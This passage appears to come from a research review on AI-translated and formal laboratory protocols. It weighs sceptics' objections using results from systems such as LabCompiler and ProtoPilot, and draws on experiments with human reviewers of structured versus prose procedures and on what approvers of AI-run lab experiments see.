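Sceptics of formal protocols see the undetected 72 °C on the qPCR plate as a sign of a general problem. Software can test whether instructions are complete, consistent and physically possible, but a reviewer also needs to know whether the experiment will work. Sceptics argue that a flawed protocol can compile into valid code and the experiment will still be flawed. They add that translation introduces new mistakes and presents guesses as exact values. They also complain that warnings, reasons and descriptions of technique fit badly into fields, so the reviewer loses clues that prose would have included.

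### Valid code for a flawed experiment

Li and colleagues, who developed LabCompiler, warn that compiling a protocol directly can produce "valid code that faithfully implements a scientifically invalid experiment".

Something similar seems to have happened in a published demonstration. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which one language model converts a written protocol into a structured form, fixed rules turn that form into robot commands, and a second model compares the result with the original text. They used it to run a Bradford assay, which measures protein by the colour change of a dye. The robot measures standards of known concentration, and software fits a line through the readings to estimate the concentrations of the unknown samples.

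The standards ran from 5 to 25 micrograms per millilitre. All five serum samples measured between 2.2 and 4.5, below the lowest standard, although the researchers had diluted them to fall within the range. Results outside the range are less reliable because the calibration line may not hold there. The translation had passed the second model's check at the first attempt, and the robot apparently did what the protocol required. The written protocol didn't mention the dilution, so no comparison with it could have exposed the problem.

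A more obvious failure occurred when Jiang and colleagues used ProtoPilot to assemble four DNA fragments and put them into bacteria. The new DNA makes bacteria resistant to the antibiotic ampicillin, so only bacteria that have taken it up should grow on plates containing the drug. In the first round, colonies also grew on the negative-control plate, and the sample plates were too crowded to pick single colonies. ProtoPilot's diagnosis was inactive ampicillin and too much liquid on each plate. A second round with fresh plates and less liquid worked.

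No check of the code could have detected that an antibiotic had lost its strength. The plating volume is more like the 72 °C error, because it was well-formed but apparently too large. ProtoPilot changed the antibiotic and the plating volume at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

These cases are good reasons not to treat a passed check as evidence about the biology. They are weaker reasons to prefer prose protocols, which would have had the same faults.

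### Guesses that look exact

A protocol written in prose leaves many values unspecified, and a robot needs all of them. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to add a reagent and "heat gently", which doesn't specify the reagent, the amount or a safe temperature. A fluent translation into code can't settle these values because they are scientific decisions, and the finished code may not show who made them.

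Shi, Meng and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on AutoDSL, built a system that makes many of these decisions automatically (*Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs*, 2024). It puts each step into a structured language, fills in missing values and reagents, and then simulates the sequence to check, for example, that a container is large enough.

The test covered 75 experiments with 1,166 steps. Groups of experienced scientists translated the same protocols, and the system's output scored above 85% for similarity to theirs on every measure. It did less well when a protocol didn't describe the work in a simple sequence, because it relied on neighbouring sentences while the experts considered the whole experiment. The scientists were instructed to estimate reasonable values for missing quantities, so a match may only mean that the system and the experts made the same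 guess.

The paper also includes a translated recipe for pasta Bolognese, which shows what can happen to ordinary instructions.

| Recipe | Program |
|---|---|
| Keep the garlic on medium to high heat, and don't stir | 325 °F, with nothing about stirring |
| Add the wine slowly so that the temperature doesn't drop | 1 mL per second, with no reason |
| Simmer for 5 to 10 minutes | 7.5 minutes at 211 °F |
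| Heat the oil in a saucepan and sauté the onions | The onions cook in a different container from the oil |

The 7.5 minutes is harmless in a sauce, but a reviewer who saw "7.5 min" in a laboratory protocol would probably assume somebody had measured it, and wouldn't know that five minutes was also acceptable.

A more serious error is that the program never adds the onions to the sauce, even though every line is well formed. The system tracks what each step produces and which later step uses it, but the sautéing step doesn't name a product, so the system has nothing to track. The recipe was only an illustration, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes like this than GPT-3.5, which the system used.

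AI agents that write protocols from a short request have to guess even more. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, most errors came from the agent making assumptions when it could have asked the scientist. When told to weigh a vial, it assumed the balance didn't need zeroing. The protocol was valid, but the weight would be wrong if the balance didn't start at zero. The paper counts all ten of the agent's weighing protocols as correct, so the high success rate it reports doesn't reflect this kind of imprecision.

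The agent also received a one-line request to optimize the crystallization of a drug. Its first plan aimed only for high yield, whereas the laboratory that developed the process also optimized purity and the removal of impurities. Robots could have carried out the agent's plan perfectly and still produced a large amount of impure product. The researchers blame the open-ended request more than the agent, which is fair, but busy scientists will often write requests like that.

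Building the same protocol by hand takes about 3,800 clicks and keystrokes, compared with 140 using the agent. Most of the steps saved are tedious, but some set values that a scientist working by hand would have had to think about.

ProtoPilot has a library of stored "skills" for turning vague descriptions into values that a robot can use. This seems to help its code pass the automated checks, but passing is not the same as being faithful to the protocol:

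| System | Code that passed the checks | Fidelity to the protocol (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPilot | 96.6% | 94.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 98.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.5% | 97.9 |

The general-purpose models usually wrote code that failed, but their code followed the protocol slightly more closely than ProtoPilot's did. ProtoPilot is still a much better choice for running a robot, and its fidelity is high. However, a supervisor can't infer from a pass that the code does exactly what the protocol specifies.

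### Warnings, reasons and technique

The recipe also shows why sceptics worry about losing technique. "Don't stir" disappeared, as did the reason for adding the wine slowly. A cook who knows the reason can pour even more slowly if the sauce stops simmering. Reasons can also help a reviewer. If a protocol explains that a step should keep an enzyme cold, a later instruction to leave the tube on the bench looks suspicious. A reviewer who sees only a temperature in a field has to work out the purpose.

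It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because the recipe is one example and none of these projects tested whether reviewers miss more errors when a format removes warnings and reasons.

Prose often lacks this information too. Jiang and colleagues say that protocol texts frequently omit experts' practical knowledge, which is partly why they wrote it into ProtoPilot's skills. The everyday protocols that Giraldo checked, for example, contained no warnings.

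Some formats also preserve much of the technique. LabCompiler has separate actions for vortexing, stirring, shaking, inverting a tube by hand, and mixing with a pipette, rather than a single "mix". It can also keep a description such as "gently" without converting it to a number.

### How LabCompiler repairs a protocol

LabCompiler tries to repair flawed protocols before it writes any code. A language model looks for errors and proposes the smallest change that would fix each one. A further check tests whether the change solves the problem, leaves the rest of the protocol unchanged and is consistent with the other steps. If not, the model tries again, up to 12 times. If the last attempt also fails, LabCompiler marks the protocol as unresolved and won't compile it.

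The system records the problem, the supporting evidence and the correction for every change it accepts. It is supposed to fill a gap only when the evidence justifies doing so and to leave other ambiguities for a person to resolve.

On the qPCR plate, step 5 adds 2 µL of water to the control wells, which is reasonable evidence that the "2" in step 4 also means 2 µL. The 24 wells in step 3 justify a larger batch of master mix. The protocol doesn't give the right temperature for the primers, so LabCompiler should prompt the user to check the 72 °C rather than change it to 60 °C. But it can only do that if the model identifies the value as one that may be wrong.

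LabCompiler then builds two graphs of the repaired protocol. In the *semantic experiment graph*, each operation lists its materials, values and conditions, the operations it depends on, and the exact text it came from. Fixed rules then produce the *canonical action graph*, which uses only the 26 standard actions and writes out each repetition. Dispensing master mix into 24 wells is one operation in the first graph and 24 transfers in the second. Neither graph adds numbers that the protocol doesn't give.

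Neither graph specifies a machine. Afterwards, LabCompiler groups related actions and assigns each group to one of 45 supported devices or to a person. It then writes the code for the devices and checks it, using a simulator where one exists.

The semantic graph is probably the more useful of the two for a reviewer because it is shorter and includes the text. It also makes the translation more accurate. When Li and colleagues removed it and generated the standard actions directly, the score for preserving relationships between steps fell from 94.6 to 85.4 out of 100.

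LabCompiler labels a protocol "verified" once it has passed the repair stage. Its developers explain that this is an internal status and doesn't prove that the experiment is scientifically correct. A supervisor who sees only the label could easily mistake it for proof.

### LabCompiler's results on planted and real errors

The main test used 2,000 protocols, each with one planted error, divided equally among four categories. To create an ambiguity, for example, the researchers might change "500 µL of PBS" (a salt solution) to "an appropriate amount of buffer". Each system had to name the category of error and repair the protocol. Two language models scored the repairs, giving 2 points for a full repair, 1 for a partial one and 0 for a failure, and the researchers converted the average to a 0 to 100 scale. Human experts rescored a sample, and their overall scores differed from the models'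 by less than two points.

The table compares LabCompiler with the best general-purpose system in each column. "Codex" is a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Planted error | Category named correctly: best general system | Category named correctly: LabCompiler | Repair score: best general system | Repair score: LabCompiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 81.8% (Codex) | 93.8% | 39.3 (Codex) | 44.4 |
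| Ambiguity | 48.8% (Codex) | 64.2% | 30.5 (Codex) | 35.3 |
| Wrong parameter or reagent | 79.4% (Claude Opus 5) | 85.6% | 61.2 (Claude Opus 5) | 63.9 |
| Cross-step inconsistency | 54.4% (Claude Opus 5) | 66.8% | 57.4 (Codex) | 72.4 |

Cross-step inconsistencies were hard to identify but comparatively easy to repair, probably because the protocol usually contains the information needed to fix them. Once a system detects that 24 wells need more than 20 reactions' worth of master mix, it can calculate the right amount.

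LabCompiler nearly always detected that a step was missing, but its repair score for these errors was only 44.4, because a repair required identifying the missing step. In a smaller test, repeated checking raised the repair score by 10.4 points for cross-step inconsistencies but by only 1.7 for missing steps.

Ambiguity had the lowest scores for both tasks. But the repair score may be unfair to a cautious system, because the scoring rules give 0 if the problem remains and don't mention any credit for asking a person, which is often the right response to a phrase like "an appropriate amount".

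The table shows LabCompiler with a memory of lessons from 400 practice protocols. Without the memory, its average repair score was 46.9, almost the same as Codex's. But LabCompiler runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a weaker model that scored 35.9 by itself. The repair procedure raised that model's score by 11 points, and adding the memory put LabCompiler ahead of the best general systems.

The practice protocols had the same kinds of planted error as the test, so the memory might only have helped LabCompiler recognize planted errors. The second test is better evidence because it used 259 protocols with real mistakes, none of which had contributed to the memory. They came from teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition for students, and experts had written a correction for each. With the memory, LabCompiler identified the right category in 76.8% of cases, up from 54.4%, and its repair score rose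 from 45.8 to 55.5. The memory clearly helped with real errors too, but a score of 55.5 still leaves a lot for a human reviewer to fix.

Every protocol in both tests contained an error, so the tests couldn't measure how often LabCompiler would make unnecessary changes to a correct protocol. That rate matters a lot if a laboratory uses LabCompiler every day.

### From the graph to the robot

LabCompiler preserves a protocol's meaning well until the code generation step. On 50 protocols, its canonical action graphs scored 96.4 out of 100 for including the right operations, 96.2 for details such as volumes and temperatures, and 94.6 for the relationships between steps. The researchers also reworded each protocol ten times without changing its meaning, and the graphs stayed almost the same.

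In a separate test on 100 protocols, only 63.3% of the groups of actions meant for a machine became code that passed the device's checks, and the code's fidelity score was 53.8.

The average fidelity score of 53.8 counts groups with no working code as zero, so it doesn't show that almost half the meaning is lost between the graph and the robot. Dividing 53.8 by 0.633 suggests that the working code averaged at most about 85. That is still lower than the scores for the graph, although the two tests used different protocols.

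A supervisor will know when LabCompiler fails to produce code. Distortions in working code are more dangerous, because they trigger no error message and few biologists can read the code well enough to find them. Li and colleagues didn't run any of these protocols in a laboratory, so we don't know how many of the distortions would have affected a result.

### Which objections survive

The objection about hidden guesses has the best replies. LabCompiler's record of changes lets a supervisor see that "2" became "2 µL" and why. But the record covers only what the system changed, so a supervisor who reads nothing else would miss any error the model overlooked.

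Asking a person also helps. *From Prompts to Protocols* describes an agent with a tool for asking the scientist up to ten questions. With the tool, the agent noticed that the crystallization request didn't specify what to optimize, and asked before writing the protocol. But the agent decides when to use the tool, so it has to notice the gap first. LabCompiler's low scores for ambiguity suggest that models often miss such gaps.

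A second model can also compare the translation with the source. Choi and colleagues tested this on 30 protocols for ELISA, a method that uses antibodies to detect a particular protein, with seven models as translators and three as checkers. Feedback from Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's translations from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick passed too many faulty translations, and their feedback made almost no difference.

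The researchers also found that models gained almost nothing from checking their own work. But they tested this only with GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, which were also poor at checking other models' work, and GPT-5's own translations were almost perfect to begin with. The study therefore shows that the choice of checker matters, but it is weaker evidence about self-checking in general.

Nearly all the remaining errors arose when a model turned prose into structure, rather than when fixed rules produced the robot's commands. A reviewer with limited time should therefore compare the structured version with the original text before looking at the commands.

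Hidden guesses are mostly a design problem, because a system can largely avoid them by leaving unknown values blank and showing the evidence for the rest, rather than writing "7.5 min" without explanation. High average fidelity isn't enough, since the audit of BioPlanner's pseudocode found that the errors were concentrated in a minority of protocols.

The objection that valid code can run a flawed experiment is still mostly right. If the source wrongly says 72 °C, a second model that compares the code with the source will approve code that repeats the error. LabCompiler might flag the temperature, but it left many real errors in the iGEM protocols unrepaired or only partly repaired. This is a strong argument against relying on a compiler's approval, though it doesn't show that free prose would be safer.

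The worry about lost technique has the least evidence behind it and probably the easiest remedy, which is to show the original sentence beside the structured fields. LabCompiler already stores that text. When an AI system writes directly in a formal language, there is no original sentence to show, so the format needs a place for warnings and reasons, and the AI system has to fill it in.

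## Do people find more errors, or find them faster, in structured text?

The three views lead to different predictions about human reviewers. If formal steps help readers directly, people should find more errors in a structured protocol than in prose, or find the same ones faster, even without software warnings. If the benefit comes from automated checks, the warnings should matter much more than the format. If the sceptics are right, neither will help much with an error like the 72 °C, which readers need to know the science to catch. Researchers have tested readers of procedures and specifications for decades, but many of their experiments measured how well people followed or understood a text rather than how well they found faults in it, so they test review only indirectly.

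### How to measure a review

The most important measure is the share of errors found. Researchers can calculate it only if they know how many errors the text contains, so they often plant the errors themselves. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a trial of mentoring for trainee doctors, used five medical manuscripts with ten planted errors in each.

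A fair test must include some correct documents and count false alarms, because a reviewer who flags every step will find every error. *Evaluation of the Pediatric Regional Anesthesia Time‐Out Checklist* describes a good design for this. Teams went through 12 simulated procedures, only four of which contained an error. The first procedure was always error-free, and there were never two procedures with errors in a row.

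Speed can mean the time per protocol or the number of errors found per minute, and the second can mislead. Suppose a reviewer checks two protocols of similar difficulty, each with five planted errors, and gets these invented results:

| Measure | Free prose | Structured format |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 3 of 5 (60%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Time per protocol | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Errors found per minute | 0.3 | 0.4 |
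| False alarms | 1 | 0 |

The structured version comes out ahead on everything except the share of errors found, which is what decides whether the plate works.

Reviewers' confidence is also worth recording, because a tidy table might make them surer of their judgement without improving it, and a reviewer who feels sure is less likely to ask a colleague.

In experiments on software documentation, differences between individuals accounted for much of the variation in performance. Having each person review both formats, with a different protocol in each, is therefore better than comparing two small groups.

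### Layout, explicit content and warnings

A structured protocol usually differs from prose in three ways at once, and it's easy to credit the format with all of them.

| Effect | What changes for the reviewer | Example from the qPCR plate |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | The same words are easier to scan | The bare "2" stands in a column of volumes |
| Explicit content | The protocol includes information that the prose left out | "Plate cover: none" appears before the heating step |
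| Warnings | Software points to a problem | "Master mix runs out at well C7" |

Layout can help by itself. In *Typographic features of text and their contribution to the legibility*, Lonsdale had 30 students look up answers in passages of about 800 words, without time pressure, and each student used three layouts. The one that followed legibility guidelines had about 70 characters per line and generous spacing, while the worst had 115 smaller characters per line. Students did better with the legible layout, although it was still ordinary prose. Looking up specific information is only part of what a reviewer does, but a laboratory could get this benefit without adopting a formal language.

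A template may give readers more to check by prompting writers to include information they would otherwise leave out. *Effects of using structured templates for recalling chemistry experiments* asked chemistry students to write up an experiment on a blank page. Most just described what they had done, and only some included the aims, the reaction scheme or the results. However, a careful author could include the same information in an ordinary paragraph.

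Warnings don't require a structured format either. *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016) describes software that checks requirements, the documents that set out what a program should do, for signs of possible problems, even when they are written in ordinary language. Its developers thought software could not detect mistakes about the subject itself unless somebody first formalised the subject's concepts, but language models have since weakened that claim. AEGIS's discovery of bugs in the official robot tutorials is also evidence for warnings, and doesn't show how readable the scripts were.

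An experiment could separate the effects of layout, added information and software warnings by testing four versions of each protocol: the original prose, the same words in a table, the table with the missing information added, and that fuller table with software warnings.

### Experiments with laboratory protocols

A limited search found no experiment in which scientists looked for errors in the same laboratory protocol written both as prose and in a structured format, though one may exist. Material for such an experiment is available, because Li and colleagues planted errors in validated public protocols, and the unaltered originals could serve as the error-free cases.

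Reviewers could use help finding errors. BioLP-bench, a test of language models that Ivanov published in 2024, resembles real review. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the task as finding the mistake that would make an experiment fail while ignoring harmless changes. The protocols cover 11 techniques, including PCR. The graduate students who took the test as human experts scored 38%.

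Human experts scored 79% on ProtocolQA, an older set of multiple-choice questions about faulty protocols. Having a list of possible answers, which a supervisor checking a new protocol would not have, probably explains some of the gap between the two groups, although they also had different people and different questions.

Experts also find it hard to explain a failure that has already happened. For a test described in *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols they had used. For each one, they invented three mistakes in carrying it out, such as poor homogenisation, and described the failed result. Twelve other PhD scientists then tried to work out what had gone wrong. Only about a fifth of them scored above 36.4%, the 80th percentile. The test measured diagnosis rather than review, since the scientists knew that something had failed. Many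 of the mistakes also depended on practical knowledge that no protocol would contain.

The larger comparisons of formats come from teaching laboratories, where students followed a procedure that already worked. In *The effect of structured writing on achievement, time, and accuracy*, Gilson studied 898 chemistry students at Purdue University. Half received ordinary prose, and the other half received a version with headings and clearer organisation. The two groups did equally well on a quiz before the experiment and produced equally accurate data, but the structured group took about four minutes longer.

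The students still liked the structured version. They said the headings made the material easier to understand, and they wanted all their experiments written that way. This is a good reason not to judge a format by whether people like it. Teaching assistants used the structured version to look up answers to students' questions, so it may help a reviewer who already knows what to look for. But Gilson's format was closer to a good layout than to named operations with separate fields, and the procedure contained no planted errors.

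*Effects of three algorithmic representations on critical thinking, laboratory efficiency* (Coscarelli and Schwen, 1979) compared flowcharts, lists and prose over ten chemistry sessions. The differences between formats were complicated and changed from session to session, so testing a new protocol format for a single afternoon could easily give the wrong impression. The format had no detectable effect on critical thinking or final grades.

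Diagrams have done better in some classrooms. Paterson (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of Integrated Instructions in Secondary-Level Chemistry Practical Work*, describes a study by Davidowitz and colleagues in which undergraduates redrew written instructions as flow diagrams before using them. The students worked faster, had fewer failed experiments and understood more of what they were doing. Paterson points out that redrawing also took them through the procedure an extra time. The benefit may therefore have come from making the diagram rather than reading it, in which case a supervisor who receives a finished diagram from an AI system would not get it.

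Paterson also explains the split-attention effect, a common problem with diagrams. If the instructions and the picture of the apparatus are in different places, students have to keep switching between them, which takes up working memory. In his worksheets, each short instruction points to the relevant part of the apparatus. Autoprotocol instead puts well labels in a separate list.

### Following procedures on a screen

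Some experiments have compared formats for the written procedures that people use to run spacecraft, aircraft and power stations. In one pair of experiments, participants used an on-screen procedure to diagnose a fault in an imaginary system. The procedure appeared as text, more widely spaced text, or a flowchart. Participants were most accurate with the flowchart and carried out individual steps faster with it, but they took about as long overall with all three formats.

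The second experiment showed people 6, 12 or 24 lines of the procedure at a time. With six lines, they were again most accurate using the flowchart. When they could see more lines, they finished sooner but made substantially more mistakes.

In *Computer-Based Procedural Performance as a Function of Window Size and Format Type*, however, DiPalo (1993) found that people were slowest with a flowchart and fastest with a menu. They were also more accurate with 6 lines on the screen than with 18. Both studies give some support to showing a procedure in small pieces, but their results differ on whether a flowchart saves time.

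Flowcharts probably help most when a procedure has many branches, as a diagnosis does. The qPCR protocol has none, so a flowchart of it would be a column of boxes. Showing only a few steps at a time could make the protocol harder to review, because the reader has to compare the batch in step 2 with the wells in step 3.

Newer systems can also show live information in the procedure. Hall (2023) tested computer-based procedures for nuclear operators and found some benefit from showing the plant's indicators inside the procedure, but not from adding controls as well. A protocol viewer could similarly show, beside each transfer, the volume left in the tube. That would probably help a reviewer notice the shortage of master mix, though the benefit would come from the software doing the subtraction.

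### Understanding restricted language

A controlled language keeps ordinary sentences but restricts their vocabulary and grammar. It differs from ordinary writing much less than a formal language does, and readers need little or no training.

Aircraft manufacturers use a controlled language called Simplified English. An experiment published in 1995 compared maintenance procedures written with and without it. Readers understood the more complex procedure better in Simplified English and found information in it more easily, and they took about the same time with either version. Non-native speakers seemed to gain more than native speakers, but the groups were too unequal in size for a proper test. Participants answered questions about the procedures but didn't look for mistakes in them. Still, a reviewer who misunderstands a step is unlikely to notice that it is wrong, and many laboratories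 have staff who read protocols in a second language.

Martel, Arguel and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centered Approach to Designing and Evaluating Controlled Languages in the Nuclear Industry*, tested individual rules. They took 20 instructions from French nuclear documents and rewrote each according to one of ten rules. They also wrote cooking instructions with the same grammar, so that nuclear knowledge would not help. The 89 participants, 55 of them nuclear engineers, first memorised three digits, then read a sentence and judged whether a statement about it was true. Holding the digits in memory made them rely more on the wording than on what they already knew.

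Four of the ten rules improved understanding. Three of these helped everyone:

- Say what to do rather than what not to do.
- Write quantities as numerals.
- Use a standard form such as "5 or more".

The remaining successful rule was to spell out both sides of a condition with "if" and "otherwise". It helped everyone with the cooking instructions, but it didn't help engineers with the nuclear ones. Martel and colleagues explain that the engineers could work out the intended meaning from their knowledge of the plant, and may not have noticed the ambiguity.

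Experts may overlook ambiguity when asked whether a protocol is clear. A molecular biologist may read "repeat the extraction" and immediately picture a particular set of steps, as most of the biologists did when BioCoder's developers asked them. An experienced supervisor could therefore approve an ambiguous protocol because its meaning seems obvious, and a new technician or a language model could then read it differently.

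The six rules that didn't help included a limit of 25 words per sentence. Replacing pronouns with nouns didn't help either, but that test was weak because participants saw each sentence alone. In a real protocol, "add it to the tube" is confusing when "it" could be the product of any of three earlier steps. A test of single sentences also can't include inconsistencies between steps.

### Understanding formal notation

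Formal specifications are closer to the languages that LabOP and BPL use, and experiments with them give a rough idea of what happens when people have to read something other than prose. Many of these experiments use Z, a notation that describes software in mathematical logic.

*Formal Specification Comprehension* (2014) reports a test that resembles checking a translated protocol. In part of it, 25 students read a description in ordinary language, then a version in the formal notation Z, and decided whether the Z version described the same situation correctly. The students had completed about 700 hours of mathematics and theoretical computer science. They correctly understood 89% of the common mathematical expressions and 83% of the simple "if A, then B" statements. A biologist would probably do worse with Z, though protocol languages rarely need logic of this kind.

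Formal notation doesn't remove ordinary mistakes in reasoning. Vinter (1998), in *Evaluating formal specifications*, tested whether people reading Z make the same errors that psychologists had found with everyday sentences. The results suggest that the readers' reasoning depended partly on whether a statement was about something familiar and whether it contained negatives. Martel and colleagues also found that negatives made prose harder to understand, so a protocol language should probably avoid them.

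Several experiments compared one formal version with another. Finney, Fedorec and Fenton (1997) found that people understood a Z specification better when it was divided into blocks of about 20 lines than when it was one long text. Much smaller blocks brought no further benefit. The same may be true of long robot protocols, where dozens of tiny groups might be as hard to read as one long list.

Razali (2007) gave 41 students a specification in a purely textual formal notation and another that combined formal notation with diagrams. After only a few hours of training, the students answered questions about the combined version accurately, and faster than questions about the textual one. This supports LabOP's decision to offer a diagram as well as a file. Neither version was prose, so the experiment didn't test whether a diagram works better than a well-written page of instructions.

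### Searching for faults in software requirements

Software engineers have long inspected requirements for faults before anyone writes the program, much as scientists review a protocol before a run. Their experiments on these inspections are the best available evidence on review itself.

The most relevant study, *An Empirical Investigation of the Defect Detection Capabilities of Requirements Specification Languages*, tested what people notice while turning prose into a formal version. Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues gave seven small teams of students a nine-page description of the Tamagotchi, an electronic toy pet, with 57 known defects: 38 ambiguities, 13 omissions and 6 conflicts. Each team spent at least 100 hours building a model in a different specification language, usually with software that could check or simulate it. The four teams in Kaiserslautern reported problems as they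 found them and received answers from the "customer", who had written the description.

Those four teams reported 39% of the omissions but only 14% of the ambiguities. Each team reported between 8 and 18 of the 57 defects, which is low for 100 hours of work, although one team admitted that it had reported only the problems it couldn't solve itself.

The other ambiguities are more worrying. The Kaiserslautern teams resolved 57% of them correctly without asking anyone, often without noticing that there was a choice, and misread another 20%. (Both figures exclude two of the teams.) The three Munich teams, which didn't have time to exchange questions and answers with the customer, misread 37%. With so few teams, some of that difference may come from the people or the languages, but it makes sense that access to the author would help.

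This weakens the argument that writing a protocol as formal steps reveals its ambiguities. BioCoder's developers did notice an ambiguity this way, but these students usually picked a meaning and carried on. Kamsties and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the prose for ambiguity before formalising it. They also warn that customers are reluctant to read requirements in an artificial language and so can miss a misreading.

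No group in the experiment simply searched the prose for faults, so the results don't show whether formalising it revealed more than careful reading would have. The researchers also left out defects that required subject knowledge to spot, so an equivalent test on the qPCR plate might include the 72 µL shortage but would exclude the 72 °C error and probably the missing seal.

Daun, Brings and Weyer (2017), in *On the Impact of the Model-Based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews*, tested the effect of presentation alone. Their students had two conflicting versions of a specification for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, both drawn as diagrams of messages between components. They saw them either as two separate diagrams or as one merged diagram with the differences marked. For each of 34 statements about what the system should do, they decided whether it was true of one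 version, both or neither. The results for the 36 students who took the task seriously were:

| Versions compared | Display | Correct decisions | Time per correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few differences | Merged | 82% | 38 seconds |
| Few differences | Separate | 81% | 68 seconds |
| Many differences | Merged | 68% | 67 seconds |
| Many differences | Separate | 69% | 62 seconds |

The merged diagram made reviewers much faster when there were few differences, but it didn't make them more accurate. The times are only approximate, because the students worked online and could have been interrupted. AI systems often change a few values in a protocol that a supervisor has already approved, and marking those changes in one document should save time. A merged view may not help if the system has rewritten half the protocol.

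Daun and colleagues also cite their earlier experiment, in which reviewers using message diagrams were faster and more accurate than reviewers using the original specification. This is some of the better evidence that a format can improve review, but the diagrams were made specifically for review. A format designed for robots or data exchange may not work as well.

What reviewers look for often matters more than the notation. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) reports an experiment in which some reviewers received a general checklist, some worked without one, and others received a method for finding one class of fault. The reviewers with a specific method found more faults overall, while those with the general checklist did no better than those without one. Meetings to combine the results didn't help, because the reviewers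 lost about as many faults in discussion as they gained.

Most later results are consistent with this. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found no significant difference between checklists and unguided reading in faults found, effort or false alarms. In *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020), students who used a reading method tailored to security found a median of 69% of the defects, compared with 23% for those without it. But in an experiment on software designs, a checklist and a method based on different users' perspectives performed almost equally, at 70% and 69%.

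With a general checklist, reviewers of the qPCR plate might check that every step has a temperature and a volume. With a specific method, one reviewer would follow the master mix from tube to well and add up the volumes, and another would list everything each tip has touched before it reaches a control. Reviewers can do both tasks with a prose protocol, but a structured one would make them easier because the volumes and tips are already in their own fields. The instructions to the reviewer may well help more than the fields do.

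### Biologists who do not program

Most participants in the software experiments were computer science or engineering students. Inspection studies that compared students with professional programmers found that the two groups' scores differed, but almost all the comparisons between methods had the same result in both groups. This suggests that the students' results apply to professional programmers, but it is little evidence about biologists, who may never have read a formal specification.

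Scientific training alone doesn't seem to make people comfortable with formal notation. One geophysics software project wrote its requirements in plain English because most of the future users, who had backgrounds in physics or mathematics, weren't comfortable with a formal language. The developers needed those users' opinions on the product, so they needed a document the users would read. A laboratory that asks a biologist to approve a protocol in JSON or RDF has the same problem.

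Protocol languages are probably easier to read than the results with Z suggest. An instruction to move 2 µL from one tube to another contains no logic, and most biologists read tables of reagents and volumes every day. Readers are more likely to have trouble with features borrowed from programming, such as loops, default values and well numbers that start at zero. The findings on merged diagrams and small blocks should apply to protocols better than the Z results do, because they don't depend on knowing a notation.

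The two groups differ most in what they know. A biologist may spot the 72 °C or the missing seal, but Kamsties and colleagues deliberately left out faults of this kind. The software experiments therefore can't show whether a structured format helps people find the errors that a laboratory most needs a human reviewer to catch. BioCoder's trials involved biologists, but they tested whether people could recognise or follow a correct protocol.

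## What the approver sees in laboratories run by AI agents

Laboratories that let AI agents run instruments have to choose what to show the person who approves a run, and the experiments on readers don't settle which format that person should review. The approver could see the code, a plain-language version, a simulation, a list of changes, or only the steps that a check has flagged. This choice partly determines which errors the approver can notice.

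### Five views of one run

For the qPCR plate, the options compare as follows.

| What the approver sees | Benefit | Risk | Does the 72 °C appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | It is exactly what the machine will run | Few biologists read code well, and long files invite skimming | Yes, among many other values |
| Text version | Any biologist can read it | It may leave out something that is in the code | Yes, in an ordinary sentence |
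| Simulation | It shows the effect of each step, such as an empty tube | It covers only what its developers modelled | Perhaps as a setting, but the simulated run finishes normally |
| List of changes | It is quick to read after a revision | Errors in the unchanged part stay out of sight | Only if someone has just changed it |
| Exceptions only | One person can oversee many runs | An error that triggers no alert reaches the machine unseen | Only if a rule covers it |

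The views that save the most time are also the most likely to hide an error such as a wrong temperature. A sensible compromise might be to show the full text of a new protocol once, in the style of BioCoder's English or LabOP's paper version, and then to show a list of changes, like LabCompiler's record of repairs.

A green tick in any of these views can mislead the approver. Suppose software has supplied the missing unit, enlarged the batch of master mix, added a seal and replaced the used tip. Every check now passes, so the approver sees a tick beside each step, including the 72 °C step. That tick is accurate, since the temperature is in the right format and within the instrument's range, but a busy supervisor could easily take it to mean that the experiment is sound. A label such as "format and instrument range checked" would be harder to misread. The screen could also list the values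 that no check covers, so that the supervisor knows where to look.

### One approval for a whole series

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval screen in unusual detail. At the University of Toronto, chemists prepared a plate of 28 wells by hand to compare six oxidant systems (the chemicals that drive a dye-making reaction) at four amounts each, with four wells as controls. An AI agent then decided which well to measure next, sent the job to the instrument and interpreted the result.

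The agent drafts a plan for the whole series before starting it, and software tests the planned method against the instrument's requirements. A card with Approve and Deny buttons then shows the objective, the wells that the agent may measure, the method, and the maximum number of injections (one measurement each). Once a person has approved the card and switched on agent execution, the agent can submit jobs without asking again, and software checks each job against the approved limits.

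A card this short is easy to read in full, but the wording of a single line can change what the agent recommends. In this experiment, the two oxidant systems based on hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach, used up nearly all the starting material but made at most about 8% as much dye as the best well. If the objective on the card had been to use up the starting material, every software check would still have passed, and the agent could have recommended the wrong chemical. This didn't happen because the researchers had asked for the most product, but an approver would have needed to know the chemistry to see why the wording mattered.

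The maximum number of injections may affect how the agent searches, though an approver would probably see it only as a limit on cost. In later replays with stored data, the agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection. In a single replay with 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and didn't reach the best one until the 21st. That replay may not be typical.

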